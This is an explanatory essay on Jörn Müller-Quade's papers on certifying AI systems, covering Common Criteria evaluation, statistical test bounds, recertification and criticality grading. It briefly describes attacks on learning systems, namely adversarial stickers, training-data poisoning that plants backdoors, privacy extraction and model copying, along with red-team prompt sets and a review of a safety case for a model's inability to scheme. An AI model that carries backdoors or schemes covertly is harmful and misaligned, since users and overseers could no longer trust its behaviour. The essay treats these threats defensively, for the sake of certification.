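# Jörn Müller-Quade on the certification, criticality and trustworthiness of AI systems

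## Trustworthy AI as a problem of IT security, 2017 to spring 2020

Jörn Müller-Quade is professor of cryptography and security at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany. Between 2019 and 2021 he led or co-led several expert papers on how a buyer, a hospital or an authority can know that an AI system deserves trust. He and his co-authors rely largely on certification, meaning a check by an independent third party, which they would reserve for uses where a failure could do serious harm.

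Cryptography is the study of how to keep data secret and unaltered when someone is trying to read or change them. People trained in cryptography assume there is an attacker, and they ask exactly what any protective measure guarantees and under which assumptions.

Müller-Quade did this work within Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), a German network of AI experts. The federal research ministry founded it in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, and of an advisory forum on autonomous systems. Nearly 200 people from research, business and society belong to it, according to the platform's *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025), and they are unpaid. The research minister and acatech's president co-chair it. The platform describes itself as an independent broker, but it also wants to help Germany become a leading supplier of trustworthy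 AI, and this goal is relevant to its members' warnings against overregulation.

In April 2020 Müller-Quade headed Plattform Lernende Systeme's working group on IT security, privacy, law and ethics, according to the platform's press release *Patientendaten schützen, Diagnosen verbessern* (2020). *Trustworthy AI Systems*, an undated interview on the platform's website, also calls him head of the group, but his role is certain only for 2020.

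The members of a working group write its papers together. Müller-Quade wrote *Künstliche Intelligenz und IT-Sicherheit* (2019) with seven co-authors. The eight came from three universities, Infineon, Deutsche Telekom, Giesecke+Devrient, Rohde & Schwarz and the federal office that certifies security products. His name is listed first, but any given sentence may be his, a colleague's or a compromise all eight could accept. The sources for his personal view are the interview and a few press quotations.

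### Certificates, seals and official approval

The platform uses the term "learning system" for software or a machine that does its task with a model trained on data, without anybody programming each step. To teach a program the difference between dogs and wolves, developers give it many pictures of both, each labelled with the right answer, and the program adjusts its model until it can sort new pictures. Some systems finish learning before their release, but a continuously learning system keeps changing its model while people use it, so any check of it becomes outdated as users work with later versions than the one the examiner tested.

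Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or process meets requirements set beforehand. In the November 2020 white paper *Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen*, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel distinguish three levels by who does the checking: first the maker, second the customer, and third an independent body. Certification belongs to the third level. The certifier tests against recognised standards and usually confirms the result for a limited time. It must itself be accredited, in Germany by the accreditation body DAkkS or, for certain state functions, by a public authority.

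A quality seal offers less assurance than certification, because anyone may design and award one, and the manufacturers in a sector often simply agree on the criteria among themselves. The law requires official approval and sets out the criteria for it, and an institution acting for a federal authority carries out the test, as the inspection company TÜV does for new types of car. Certification can also be compulsory, as it is for medical devices, but most manufacturers seek it voluntarily to prove quality to their customers.

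### A Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

IT security already had a working model of third-party certification. The Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) since 1999, set out how to evaluate the security of products such as smart cards, operating systems and digital tachographs. In Germany the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issues the certificates. As of March 2020 the procedure, which BSI's *Verfahrensbeschreibung zur Zertifizierung von Produkten* (2020) and the older web page BSI's *IT security certification* describe, ran as follows:

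1. The applicant, who makes or distributes the product, signs a contract with a test laboratory that BSI has recognised for the field in question. With the laboratory and BSI the applicant draws up the security target. This document describes the product and the environment in which people will use it, lists the threats it has to withstand, specifies its security functions and fixes how deep the evaluation will go.
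2. The applicant files for certification. BSI assigns a case number and names the staff who will accompany the evaluation.
3. The applicant hands over the product and its documentation, and trains the evaluators if they need it. The laboratory examines whether the maker designed, built and tested the product correctly. It also attacks the product: in penetration tests its staff try to get past the security functions with the skill and means that the security target assumes of an attacker.
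4. BSI follows each evaluation so that different laboratories reach comparable verdicts, and it alone accepts the final report.
5. BSI issues the certificate with a certification report, provided that the product meets the criteria and the interior ministry sees no overriding public interest against it. If the applicant agrees, BSI publishes the report.

A laboratory may also advise applicants on their paperwork, but it must keep advice and evaluation separate. Applicants pay most of the external cost to the laboratory, and BSI's fees are a fraction of it.

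The depth of the evaluation ranges from EAL1 to EAL7. According to BSI's older description, evaluators examine the detailed design and the source code only from EAL4 upward. Higher levels also require a formal security model, a mathematical statement of what the product must never allow. At every level, the certificate covers only what the security target states. If the target specifies a casual thief and a locked server room, the certificate remains accurate even if the product fails against a well-funded thief or in a public hallway.

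### Attackers and learning systems: the 2019 paper

An evaluator can learn little about what a neural network will do from its source code, which describes layers of simple calculations. The network's behaviour depends on numerical weights, often millions of them, which are set by training and which no evaluator can read as a design. Müller-Quade says in the interview that even experts often cannot follow how an AI system reaches a decision, and that certification "becomes much more difficult if one cannot understand the system". Customers are even less able to understand it, so he wants certificates to give them orientation.

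The 2019 paper on AI and IT security considers AI as a tool for defenders, a tool for attackers, and a target of attacks.

AI's main use for defenders is detecting intrusions. Conventional detection software compares network traffic with the signatures of known attacks and misses new ones. A learning system can learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. This helps a profession short of staff; BSI alone sent about 16 million warning e-mails in 2018. The authors note that such a system can separate normal from abnormal traffic, but that deciding whether an anomaly is malicious still takes a human analyst or rules an analyst has written. They add that an analyst facing a complex situation may come to trust the system blindly.

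Attackers can use the same methods. They can buy the security products, train their malware against them in a laboratory and learn which traffic passes as legitimate. They can also automate the research for fraudulent e-mails tailored to one victim, and imitate a voice or a typing rhythm. In April 2019 the authors judged that attackers were still behind in the broad use of AI. Müller-Quade was more urgent in his comment in acatech's *The race in IT security*, saying that AI was "sparking a new race between attackers and defenders" and that businesses and authorities had to act quickly.

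The part that matters most for certification concerns attacks on the learning systems themselves. Müller-Quade and colleagues sort them by the phase they disturb:

- **Attacks on the prediction.** The attacker alters what the system perceives. Researchers had put stickers on a stop sign, and a vehicle's recognition system no longer identified it correctly.
- **Attacks during learning.** The attacker slips manipulated examples into the training data, which can run to millions of items that nobody can check one by one. In this way an attacker can plant a backdoor, for example a wrong steering movement in one special situation.
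- **Attacks on privacy.** The attacker puts cleverly chosen queries to a finished system and draws out information about the people in its training data. With a system for dosing medication, researchers had inferred patients' genetic traits.

None of these requires a flaw in the program code, so a conventional code review could pass a system that is vulnerable to all of them. The authors name four lines of research in response: hardening against manipulated inputs, automatic generation of unusual test cases, learning methods that protect personal data, and explanations of decisions. They present all four as still being tested.

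They make fewer recommendations for practice. One is that an AI system should have a technical fallback layer that keeps the whole installation running safely during malfunctions, attacks or dangerous behaviour by the system itself. They also suggest that "provable security", the cryptographer's method of deriving a guarantee from stated assumptions, could be applicable to AI, but they don't show how. In the chapter on attacks, they write that security-critical uses of learning systems demand special care, but in the recommendations they qualify this with "possibly".

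### A checkable safeguard around a learned component

Müller-Quade answers the black-box problem in one sentence of the interview, saying that developers will probably need, at least sometimes, to pair AI with "well-understood protection mechanisms". He gives no example, but the idea is familiar in security engineering. Engineers state what needs protection and who might attack it, specify the limits within which a component may operate, and arrange the system so that the guarantee does not depend on the part that nobody can inspect.

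Two-factor authentication, which the 2019 authors describe, can serve as an illustration. The user proves an identity with two independent things, typically a card and a PIN, and gets no access if either is missing or wrong. A learned component can take over a biometric check, such as recognising the user's face. Suppose a clinic wants to protect patient records in this way and adopts the rule:

*open the record only if the face matches AND the card and PIN are valid.*

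The face recognition is a neural network. The rest is a short piece of ordinary logic and a smart card, a kind of product that laboratories have evaluated under the Common Criteria for decades. Because of the AND, the network can refuse access but can never grant it alone. Hence

*P(intruder gets in) ≤ P(intruder has a valid card and its PIN),*

and this holds however badly the network performs, even if an attacker has planted a backdoor in it. If intruders obtain card and PIN in one attempt out of 1,000, at most one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. An evaluator can establish that bound without understanding the network at all. What the evaluator does have to check is that the card is sound, that the logic is correct and that no other route leads to the records.

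The safe figure remains one success in 1,000, even if the network lets an impostor through one time in ten. Multiplying the two figures to get one in 10,000 is valid only if the two failures are independent, and a thief who has targeted a particular doctor may well have collected photographs along with the card.

The rule does not help a doctor whom the network wrongly turns away, or a group of people whom it turns away more often than others, and it does not stop anyone from extracting personal data from the network. It also works only because ordinary software can verify that someone has a valid card. There is no such test for a diagnosis, since a program that could verify the diagnosis would make the learned system unnecessary. Sometimes a partial limit is possible. For example, a fixed maximum dose would block a dangerous overdose, but not the wrong drug at a permitted dose.

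### The cancer scenario: the April 2020 paper

In April 2020 the working group applied these ideas to a harder case, cancer treatment, in the white paper *Sichere KI-Systeme für die Medizin*, again with Müller-Quade as first author. The white paper follows a fictional patient, 65-year-old Anton Merk, who falls ill with lung cancer in 2024. Four AI assistants help his doctors: one assesses his electronic patient record, one reads his CT scans, one supports the surgeons and one works out a combination of drugs for chemotherapy. Afterwards he releases his data for research.

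In the accompanying press release, Müller-Quade called data the "Achilles heel" of such systems. The authors distinguish between training data that are skewed unintentionally, for instance because they come mainly from patients of one ethnic group, and data that somebody falsifies deliberately. A manufacturer might want its expensive drug at the top of the list, or a research group might want the system to agree with its published results. The authors also describe attackers who reconstruct training data, copy a model by querying it, or replace an update with a version that gives false results for one particular patient. They knew of no effective protection against the copying of models.

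Some of the proposed safeguards are simple and checkable in the way the access rule is. Only authorised people may upload training data, and they identify themselves with a professional card and PIN. Operators compare the number of new cases in the database with the known number of illnesses, because a shortfall suggests that a hospital has stopped reporting. Before using the system on a patient, staff check whether it was trained on data from that kind of patient. Encryption and signatures protect data sent to and from the patient record.

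Hospitals also need to pool data without exposing them. Cryptographic methods can compute on data while keeping them secret, but the authors found these too slow for most purposes. They preferred sending the learning system from hospital to hospital inside sealed hardware environments. For such trusted servers they called for "Auditable Security", which means clear, easily checked assumptions about the components and how they fit together. This is another form of the security target, but it covers the systems around the model and not the model's decisions.

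The authors rely on the doctor for that judgement. The doctor must treat the system's output as one opinion among several and make the final decision. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because the authors themselves expect busy doctors to look only at the results at the top of the list, and the 2019 paper had already warned of blind trust. The medicine paper also requires the system to give accurate, interpretable reasons on request. It notes that deep learning could not do so at the time, so the requirement, taken strictly, would have kept deep learning out of the clinic.

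They are cautious because nobody can foresee every relevant case. In one of their examples, the system recommends magnetic resonance imaging after a CT scan has shown lung cancer. That is right for most patients, but it risks burns for a patient with large tattoos in certain pigments. If the training data contain nothing about tattoos, no amount of testing on similar data will reveal the problem. They conclude that no current method can put an upper limit on the probability of a wrong classification. That goes a little too far, since testers can estimate an error rate for patients like those in the test set, though they cannot guarantee that the next patient will resemble those patients.

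Availability conflicts with access control. The authors argue that in an emergency, a doctor needs to know about a drug intolerance more than the patient needs secrecy, so the system should have a "break glass" mode that opens the record at once and helps to trace misuse afterwards. In the clinic example above, such a mode would be the second route that the guarantee rules out, so a designer who adds it has to restate what the safeguard still guarantees.

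The rules for approval depend on whether the system has finished learning. If it has, the main difficulty is showing why it arrives at its results. If it goes on learning, the product in the clinic soon differs from the one the authority approved, and the authors read the EU's medical device rules as excluding products that continue to learn unsupervised. This confuses unsupervised learning, which is training without the right answers attached, with continuous learning, which is training that goes on after release. A program can learn without answers and then stay fixed, and a maker can retrain a system on labelled data every week, as the authors point out.

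They do not want every software update to count as a new product. Lawmakers should instead work out, together with those affected, test rules that also cover the operation of a system and its updates. Around this core the authors propose:

- compulsory certification, with a repeat check at regular intervals;
- a label showing what each system can do and for which uses it has approval;
- a legal duty for manufacturers to repair faults through updates, where until then they had mostly recalled products;
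- power for a state-appointed body to ban a system immediately after a serious error, in which case a new version has to pass every step of approval again (recertification).

The same body would decide whether to hide the faulty system's earlier results in patients' records. The authors leave it to the future rules to define when an update requires full recertification. A panel of experts would also sample the system's recommendations, once a year at first and less often after two checks without findings. That schedule suits a finished system better than one that keeps changing, because two good years are weak evidence that a changing system will do well in the third.

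The division of roles is the least convincing part of the proposal. The state-appointed institutions would maintain the AI methods and their training and test data, and would also classify and certify the applications. BSI's scheme rightly separates advice from evaluation, and an institution that certifies a system it maintains is partly examining its own work. The proposal also includes an independent committee, ideally at the federal institute for drugs and medical devices, but it would review systems at regular intervals only after they had been certified.

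## The 2020 white paper: when to certify a learning system and what a certificate can guarantee

In April 2020, the same month as the medicine paper, Heesen and colleagues, including Müller-Quade, also published a short discussion paper on certifying AI systems. It closes with nine open questions. They cover which existing rules could apply to AI, what to certify (products, processes or people), against which criteria, when, in how much detail and by whom. They also cover how to deal with systems that keep learning, how to design a standard that Europe and later the world would accept, and which fields need certification at all.

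Their main worry was that a certificate can only describe a system at one moment. Even a system that has finished learning can start to fail when its surroundings change or its sensors wear out. They also expected the fixed costs of certification to hit start-ups and small firms hardest, and conceded that uncertified products might be cheaper, reach the market sooner and still be good. Stefan Wrobel, another co-author and head of a Fraunhofer institute for intelligent systems, suggested in acatech's *Certification of AI Systems* (2020) that "structured updates" might let a system keep learning in operation. An examiner could then presumably check each release.

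Heesen and colleagues published a white paper on these questions in November 2020. It has sixteen authors and four guest authors, including people from Bosch, SAP, ABB and the German trade union confederation.

### A ladder from no check to a ban

The authors expect most AI systems to be unproblematic. How strictly anyone should check a system depends on its criticality, the potential danger from using it in a particular application context. The higher the criticality, the more the state steps in:

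| Form of control, from low to high criticality | The authors' example |
|---|---|
| No compulsory check; the maker may adopt a code or a seal, or seek certification voluntarily | Spam filter, plagiarism detection |
| The state obliges the maker to declare conformity, commit to its own rules or let customers check the system | None |
| The state obliges companies to agree on criteria and have an accredited third party check them | None |
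| Compulsory certification by a third party that the state appoints | Allocation of university places |
| Compulsory certification by a public authority | Credit scoring by firms with great market power |
| Official approval | Autonomous driving on public roads |
| Restriction or ban | Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance |

Certification is compulsory in the strict sense at only two of the seven levels. The credit example also shows that the level depends on how the software is used. The same scoring program could fall into a lower level at a small lender, presumably because its customers can go elsewhere.

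The white paper sets no thresholds between its criticality levels. It leaves them to regulation and public debate, and says that criteria for telling the levels apart would require studies of a larger number of cases. A manufacturer therefore cannot tell from the paper which level its product belongs to. The state does the grading or delegates it when certification is compulsory, but the company or the developers grade their own system when it is voluntary. Self-grading is harmless for a spam filter, but the company also grades new uses that no authority has considered yet, and it has a reason to grade them low. In the platform's interview, *3 Questions for Jörn Müller-Quade*, Müller-Quade names only clear cases. He says that a wrong music suggestion is "certainly no drama", while autonomous driving and medical technology need certification more.

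In November 2020, the upper levels were also hard to put into practice. According to the white paper, there were hardly any known standards concrete enough to certify against, and existing test bodies often lacked the expertise and tools.

### Ten criteria for products and processes

The white paper has six minimum criteria, which examiners must always check, and four optional ones for a kind of "certification plus". It states that some criteria suit product certification better and others process certification, but its lists include all ten under both, and only the questions differ. The table gives a selection of them.

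| Criterion | Question about the product | Question about the process |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum** | | |
| Transparency, traceability and accountability | Can people trace and check its decisions? | Did someone monitor the development without gaps? |
| Functional safety and reliability | Can operators safely abort what the AI is doing? | Did the developers take measures for functional safety? |
| No unintended effects on other systems, people or the environment | Does the system prevent or minimise harmful side effects? | Did the developers estimate side effects systematically? |
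| Equality and freedom from discrimination | Are its predictions well calibrated? | Does the company have internal controls against discrimination? |
| Protection of privacy | Does it use as little data as possible, for a fixed purpose? | Does the company have internal controls for privacy? |
| Self-determination | Do people know that they are dealing with AI, and what they can do about it? | Does the company make its staff aware of the issue? |
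| **Optional** | | |
| Open interfaces | Does it work with other systems? | Did the developers review the interfaces? |
| Usability and human-centred design | Do people get what they need to take over? | Did users take part in every phase? |
| Sustainability | Does it save resources? | Does the company check its contribution to the UN goals? |
| Marked and limited functions | Does the maker mark its limits? | Does the company check whether it can restrict decisions? |

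An examiner can measure calibration. If a credit model gives a group of applicants a 20% risk of default, about 20 in 100 of them should default, and this should be true for both women and men. The examiner can also test the product for accuracy, a safe stop and its use of data. It is easier to establish from the process whether users took part in the design and whether anybody thought about side effects in time. But a company whose product discriminates can still answer yes to a process question such as "are there internal controls?"

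The white paper recommends certifying the product, or a mixture of product and process. It questions whether certifying individual developers would be worth the money, and describes certifying whole manufacturers as often impractical. It also says that the manufacturer or operator could in some circumstances carry out a process certification itself, but this would not meet the paper's own definition of certification, which requires an independent third party.

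Marking a system's limits is optional, which is odd because buyers need to know those limits to judge what a certificate is worth. Under the Common Criteria, buyers can find them in the security target. Malta's voluntary scheme, which the white paper presents as a model to learn from, requires applicants to state a system's limits with their application.

Later research has helped traceability less than any other minimum criterion. *Erklärbare Künstliche Intelligenz*, written by Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues after the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, reports interviews with experts from industry, research and certification, who considered it unrealistic to secure an AI system completely by explaining its whole model. Explanations can help developers find skewed data, but six methods applied to one picture of a butterfly gave partly different accounts of why the model had recognised it. Nobody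 can guarantee that explanations from LIME and SHAP, two very popular methods, match what the model does, so an examiner who receives one still has to test the system.

### What 30,000 trials without a failure show

Suppose examiners try a system for reading X-rays on 30,000 images, drawn independently and at random from a hospital's ordinary work, and find no failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The examiners look for the rate at which such a clean result would still happen 5% of the time:

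*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.*

For 30,000 trials, this gives an upper bound on the failure rate of just under 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases or more often would pass this test at most one time in twenty.

Finding no failures in 30,000 trials is useful, but a system that reads a million images a year could still fail almost 100 times a year. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the examiners would need three million trials without a failure. A single failure among the 30,000 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300.

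The limit applies only to the version the examiners tested. If the maker retrains the system every week and wants the same assurance each time, it needs 30,000 new images a week, or about 1.6 million a year, and somebody has to establish the right answer for each.

It also applies only to the kind of input in the test. If 300 of the 30,000 images come from children, the test shows only that the failure rate for children is below about 1 in 100, and a rate near that limit may be far too high. The test does not cover images from a new type of scanner.

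The limit gives no protection against an attacker, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that one image in a billion would trigger by chance. The 30,000 trials would almost certainly not trigger it, but the attacker can do so every time. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which introduces an audit catalogue for machine learning, lists such deliberately manipulated inputs among the challenges that certification still faces.

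Tests of current language models are often much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) covers eight public collections of prompts that testers use to try to get harmful answers from a model. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 prompts. Testers need about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance below 5%, and the largest collection has 2,100. For a harm rate of 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight collections have that many. Laboratories could publish the upper limit on the harm rate along with a clean result without further testing. That limit would apply only to prompts like those in the collection, and people who want a harmful answer will try others.

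The white paper has no rule for how much testing is enough, but *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for tests in which some failures occur. If the system probably fails once in 20,000 cases and the testers want to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need roughly 77,000 random cases. The method also corrects for a test set that differs from everyday use. For example, if a system fails in five of 10,000 driving scenes, its plain failure rate is 1 in 2,000. If all five failures occur among the 500 night scenes, and a fifth of real driving happens at night, the corrected rate is 1 in 500. The correction works only for conditions that someone thought to include in the model.

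*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) also describes how testers can calculate, after each trial, an upper bound on the probability that the next input will produce a dangerous failure of a kind they have not seen before. With high probability the bound holds throughout the test, so testers can check it as often as they like and stop once it is low enough. In its simplest form, the method assumes that all inputs come independently from one source. It would not help the tattooed patients in the medicine paper if that source included none of them.

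Only a proof could cover every input, including those an attacker chooses. In *Einsatz und Qualifizierung von Methoden der künstlichen Intelligenz in kerntechnischen Anlagen*, Gebhardt, Mbonjo and Shvab (2024) examined how to qualify AI for nuclear plants. They describe formal verification as a mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement under all possible conditions. This is difficult for deep neural networks because they have many parameters, though specialised methods can check single properties, such as whether the output stays within set bounds. Gebhardt and colleagues therefore recommend combining proofs and statistical tests with monitoring in operation.

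### Recertification, frozen versions and modules

The white paper places the first product certification at delivery, both for finished systems and for those that keep learning. Examiners may start earlier, with the specification. If they have already certified the components, they only need to check how the components work together.

After delivery, a continuously learning system must be recertified at regular intervals, which the white paper compares to the periodic inspection of a car. The intervals may grow longer if nothing irregular occurs, or if the maker can show that further learning cannot make the system less safe. Recertification is also compulsory after a recall. The right time to recertify is easier to determine with larger updates, because the maker knows when it makes them.

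The white paper suggests a "freeze" procedure for the repeat check. The examiner keeps an old version of the system and compares the current one with it to find out whether and how the system has changed. The comparison has to go case by case, because two versions can be equally accurate but make different errors. If both get 9,900 of 10,000 test cases right, but the new version fails on 100 cases that the old one got right, the errors now affect a different group of people. The procedure also cannot detect changes outside the system. Fresz and colleagues give the example of a camera that inspects products in a factory and may stop working properly when the lighting changes. The frozen version would fail in the same way, so the comparison would show no difference.

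The white paper proposes certifying by module to keep costs down. If a carmaker improves its lane-keeping assistant or its pedestrian detection, examiners would recertify only that component, not the whole car. The paper acknowledges that a new component can have unintended effects in combination with the others. A pedestrian detector that reports people earlier may be better on its own, but it could make a braking system designed for the old detector stop too often.

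The 2020 white paper goes too far in suggesting that benchmarks supplied by the manufacturer, or tests of single components, might be enough for recertification. Such lighter tests would be sensible for a car that has hardly changed since its last inspection, but a continuously learning system needs recertification precisely because it may have changed a great deal. A check that relies on the manufacturer's own figures also gives the buyer little independent assurance.

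### Can a certificate stay valid while the system changes?

Müller-Quade objects that existing certification holds back improvement. "Existing certification systems are often too slow," he said in acatech's *Certification of AI* (2020), and companies sometimes leave IT systems unchanged because recertification costs too much. This is a serious defect for security, since a company may put off a repair to keep its certificate. He said a good certificate for AI must "maintain its validity regardless of technological progress". The white paper includes the same requirement and adds that the certificate should hold regardless of the data situation.

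This is hard to reconcile with the car inspection, which has to be repeated, because a certificate that stayed valid through every change would never need renewal. The white paper calls for a balance between marketable AI, necessary recertification and the right level of detail, but it does not specify which statement about a system is supposed to remain true.

One option is to certify the process. According to the white paper, later changes to the product do not affect such a certificate. But it is a weaker guarantee, because a careful process can still produce a bad version.

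A certificate could also cover a fixed safeguard. In the clinic example, a certificate for the card-and-PIN limit would stay valid however often the face recognition is retrained. This is the most convincing reading of Müller-Quade's demand, and it fits his advice to combine AI with well-understood protection mechanisms. But it does not help with diagnoses, and even for the card and PIN, "regardless of technological progress" is too strong, since someone may find a new way to copy the card. His statement in the interview that "Certification must become an open process" is more accurate.

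Later work also considers certifying a range of permitted changes. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes how this works for medical AI. In the first application, the maker describes the changes it plans and how it will carry them out and monitor them. It can then retrain the system on more data within that plan without new approval. Monitoring must show that performance stays at the required level, including for patient groups named in advance. This answers much of Müller-Quade's complaint about cost. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) also concerns certifying model updates against a range of change declared beforehand, and is closer to the freeze comparison. The approach is harder to apply to systems whose learning nobody can plan in detail. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that it is unclear whether unpredictable drift counts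 as foreseen merely because it stays within bounds.

Researchers have also worked out when a new check is due, where the white paper relies mostly on the calendar. For an aviation system of low criticality, *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) requires recertification in four cases:

- accuracy in operation falls below the required level;
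- the data or the model's architecture change by more than 30%;
- the system gets a new mission or a new environment;
- the developers change how it handles uncertainty.

In a trial with artificial noise in the images, the drift stayed below 30%, so no recertification was due. This was a mild test, because noise makes familiar scenes harder to read without introducing unfamiliar ones.

For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) bases the amount of re-evaluation on the kind of change. A small change may need only targeted tests for new errors, while a change to the robot's body, physical powers or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system. A better average score is not enough to justify releasing an update. This approach is stricter than the white paper's lighter recertification and focuses testing where the risk has grown.

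Such rules depend on someone monitoring the system in use. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) found studies that link monitoring directly to certification, so that a change in operation triggers a new safety evaluation. It is less clear when operating data should strengthen or invalidate an earlier safety claim, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still lists finding rules for this as a research task.

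*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, combines reviews at fixed dates with continuous monitoring, scheduled attempts to defeat the safeguards and reassessment after particular events. It does not require every test to be rerun continuously. A safeguard counts in the safety argument only if there is evidence that it works, and limits on what the AI may do must be enforced outside the model. These safeguards come close to Müller-Quade's protection mechanisms, but *R-BED* also requires that they be tested repeatedly. The procedure is so far a proposal, and the benefit of dividing up the monitoring this way is a hypothesis.

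## The 2021 white paper: grading AI systems by criticality

The 2020 white paper makes the strictness of a check depend on criticality and gives a first outline of how to assess criticality. The same three lead authors, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, developed that outline in *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* (November 2021), a response to the European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021. They ask which uses of AI the law should regulate in advance and which it can leave alone. Thirteen authors and two guests signed the paper. Eight of them also comment in it under their own names, but Müller-Quade does not, so the paper shows what he was willing to sign but little about his personal view.

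### From five classes to a draft law

The idea came from consumer protection. Krafft and Zweig (2019), in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report for the federation of German consumer organisations, place each decision system in a matrix. One axis is the harm its wrong decisions can do. The other is how easily people can get a second assessment, from a competitor's system or from a human official. A shop's product recommendations sit in the safest corner and China's planned citizen score in the most dangerous one. The position in the matrix leads to one of five classes, and each class includes the duties of those below it:

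- **Class 0:** no standing duties. If a suspicion arises, for example that an advertising system shows one group dearer clothes, someone investigates afterwards.
- **Class 1:** the operator lets outsiders test the system as a black box and describes its place in the decision process.
- **Class 2:** the operator also describes the input data in full and makes its claims about quality verifiable.
- **Class 3:** a panel of experts can follow and verify everything in a reasonable time.
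- **Class 4:** nobody uses a learning system for this purpose, unless a provably large benefit outweighs the risk.

Krafft and Zweig count harm to society separately because it can exceed the sum of the individual harms. When passengers would not pay extra for their seats, Ryanair seated 35% of them apart from their group, against an average of 18% across airlines. This is an annoyance to each passenger, but in an evacuation, separated families move towards each other, possibly against the escape route, and slow everybody down. Krafft and Zweig also concede that the grade depends on who assigns it. The Chinese government, for example, would grade the citizen score as much less critical. Krafft and Zweig therefore propose that all the important parties agree on the grade in a workshop.

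Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, took up the model in its opinion of October 2019 and proposed five levels based on potential for harm. According to *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024), the second level brings duties such as transparency or monitoring, and the fifth brings a complete or partial ban. Zweig and Krafft later joined the group that wrote the 2021 white paper.

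The Commission's draft AI Act had four risk classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. A system could count as high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that already needed an independent check, or because its use appeared on a list covering areas such as education, employment and policing. The Commission could extend the list using criteria set out in Article 7. The white paper supports this approach and aims to sharpen the criteria. It sorts them into two dimensions already outlined in the 2020 paper: the possible harm to human life and other important legal interests, and people's scope for action. Criticality is highest where the possible harm is large and the scope for action is small.

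### Possible harm: severity and likelihood

Severity covers material harm, such as injury, death, damage to property or an environmental disaster, and immaterial harm, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or a threat to democracy. Both kinds can affect individuals or a whole society. The white paper gives no scale for comparing them, for example a broken leg with an unfairly rejected job application, and leaves the weighting to a public debate among everyone concerned.

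Likelihood has three factors. The first is how widely people use the system. Since nobody knows the probability of harm for most new systems, the authors take the number of users and the frequency of use as a stand-in. This works only if the systems under comparison fail about equally often, because

*expected number of harms = number of uses × probability of harm per use.*

Suppose a filter checks 10 million posts a day on a large platform and wrongly removes one in 1,000, or 10,000 posts. It also checks 5,000 posts a day on a small forum, where members write in a dialect that was rare in its training data, and wrongly removes one in five, or 1,000 posts. The filter does ten times as much harm on the platform as on the forum, not the 2,000 times that the number of uses would suggest, and a post on the forum is 200 times as likely to be wrongly removed.

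The second factor is persistence, or how long a threatening situation lasts. If each day carries an independent 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harm over thirty days is *1 − 0.99³⁰*, or about 26%. The user can often end the situation by switching the system off.

The third is controllability, which is how far the user can end or contain the threat before it does more damage. Controllability falls as systems become more closely connected, because one system's wrong output becomes another's input and the error spreads unless something detects and isolates it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) likewise argues that a model that is low-risk on its own can cause high-risk outcomes inside a larger chain of decisions. The 2020 paper by Heesen and colleagues had also recognized that a connection can lower criticality when the other system acts as a safeguard. The card and PIN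 in the clinic example do this for the face recognition. The white paper sensibly treats any combination of two AI systems as a new system that needs its own grade.

Carmakers use similar factors under the standard ISO 26262, grading a hazard by its severity, people's exposure to it and its controllability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies the same three to a frontier AI model. Google DeepMind had argued that the model was unable to scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims, but had not analysed how critical a failure of that argument would be. The reviewers estimated that criticality was high, partly because exposure could be high if Google deployed the model in systems such as Search, Android and Chrome. They recommend that reviewers always make such an estimate and compare it with the developer's. This would also help with the white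 paper's voluntary cases, in which companies grade themselves.

### Scope for action: seven aspects

The authors take four aspects of scope for action from the draft:

- **Dependence:** how much do the people affected depend on the result?
- **Vulnerability:** how weak is their position towards whoever uses the system?
- **Reversibility:** can they correct or undo the result? A customer can send back a wrong online order, but nobody can undo a death in a car accident.
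- **Legal remedies:** does the law offer them effective help?

They add three:

- **Opting out and configuration (added):** can people avoid the system, switch off functions or confirm each step? Software that recommends selling a share leaves more scope than software that sells it.
- **Ability to decide (added):** do people know and understand enough to use these options in practice?
- **Market structure (added):** can they go to another provider, or does a monopoly or a state requirement tie them to this one?

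Article 7 of the draft already covered some of the additions. Its dependence criterion included whether people could reasonably opt out of a result, and its vulnerability criterion mentioned an imbalance of knowledge. The ability to configure a system and the structure of the market are more clearly new. Listing each question separately is still useful because an assessor is less likely to skip it.

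Makers can build in opt-outs, clear information and, to some extent, reversibility, but they can't influence the other four aspects. A company can therefore lower its product's criticality by giving people more control over it, an incentive that a fixed list doesn't provide. An opt-out buried in a menu shouldn't lower the criticality, because the white paper requires opt-outs that people can use in practice.

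The paper distinguishes users, such as a doctor, from the people affected, such as her patient, but then describes several aspects of this dimension as options "of the users". A stock trader is both user and affected person, but a job applicant is only affected, and an employer's freedom to reconfigure its recruitment software doesn't help the applicants it rejects. The dimension makes sense only if assessors always read it as the scope of the people affected.

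### One detector in two settings

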